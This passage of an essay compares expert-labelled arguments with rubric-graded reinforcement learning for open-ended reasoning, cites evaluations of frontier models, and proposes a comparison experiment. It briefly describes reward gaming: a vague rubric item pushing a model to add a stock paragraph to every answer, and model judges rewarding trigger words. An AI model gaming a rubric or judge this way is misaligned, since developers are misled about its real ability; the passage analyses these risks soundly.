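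In November, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong and colleagues explain that such tasks require a model to gather context, use tools and handle complexity. Better judgement about arguments might help with some of these, but nobody has shown that training on labelled arguments would improve that judgement.

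In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Epoch's results are consistent with this gap, but 11 tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and a graphic can fail for reasons that have little to do with reasoning.

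### Labels or rewards

The main rival to annotated data is more reinforcement learning. Where a program can check the answer, the rival has the better record, and in Huan and colleagues' comparison it also did less damage to other skills. For open-ended questions, developers can replace the program with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should do. A judge model gives each item k a mark s_k between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted average

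$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for the question about speed cameras might give three points for noticing that the council chose the roads after a bad year, two for asking about roads without cameras, and one for reporting the fall in crashes correctly. An answer that does only the last two earns three of the six points, a score of 0.5.

In the ten minutes it takes to label one argument, an expert can write a rubric for grading hundreds of a model's attempts. But the rubric rewards only what the expert thought of. An answer pointing out that a new bypass took half the traffic off those roads might be the best one and still get no credit. A vaguer item, such as "considers other explanations", would allow for the bypass, but it would also encourage the model to add a standard paragraph about luck to every answer, relevant or not.

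The judge is another weak point. Li and colleagues cite studies in which model judges rewarded certain trigger words, and warn that if a judge's prompt and rubric stay secret, a gain may reflect that judge's preferences. They want developers to publish both. A judge's mistakes do much less harm when it tags text than when it assigns rewards.

A rubric is also annotated data, since somebody has to write down what good reasoning about the question would include. Checking the judge takes more annotation, such as arguments that experts have already scored. So a builder has to decide whether the same experts should work on examples of reasoning or on rubrics. Examples of good reasoning seem more useful when a model seldom gets anywhere on a type of problem, because rewards would have little to reinforce. If the model succeeds now and then, rubrics are probably the better use of the experts' time.

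An experiment could compare the two directly. In 1,000 hours, experts could produce either 6,000 labelled arguments or 6,000 rubrics, at ten minutes each. One copy of a model would train on text tagged by a judge trained on the labels, and another would train by reinforcement learning with the rubrics, with the same computing power. Both would then answer questions from fields that neither the labels nor the rubrics cover. Experts who had written neither would have to grade the answers, because either judge could favour the model trained on its own verdicts.
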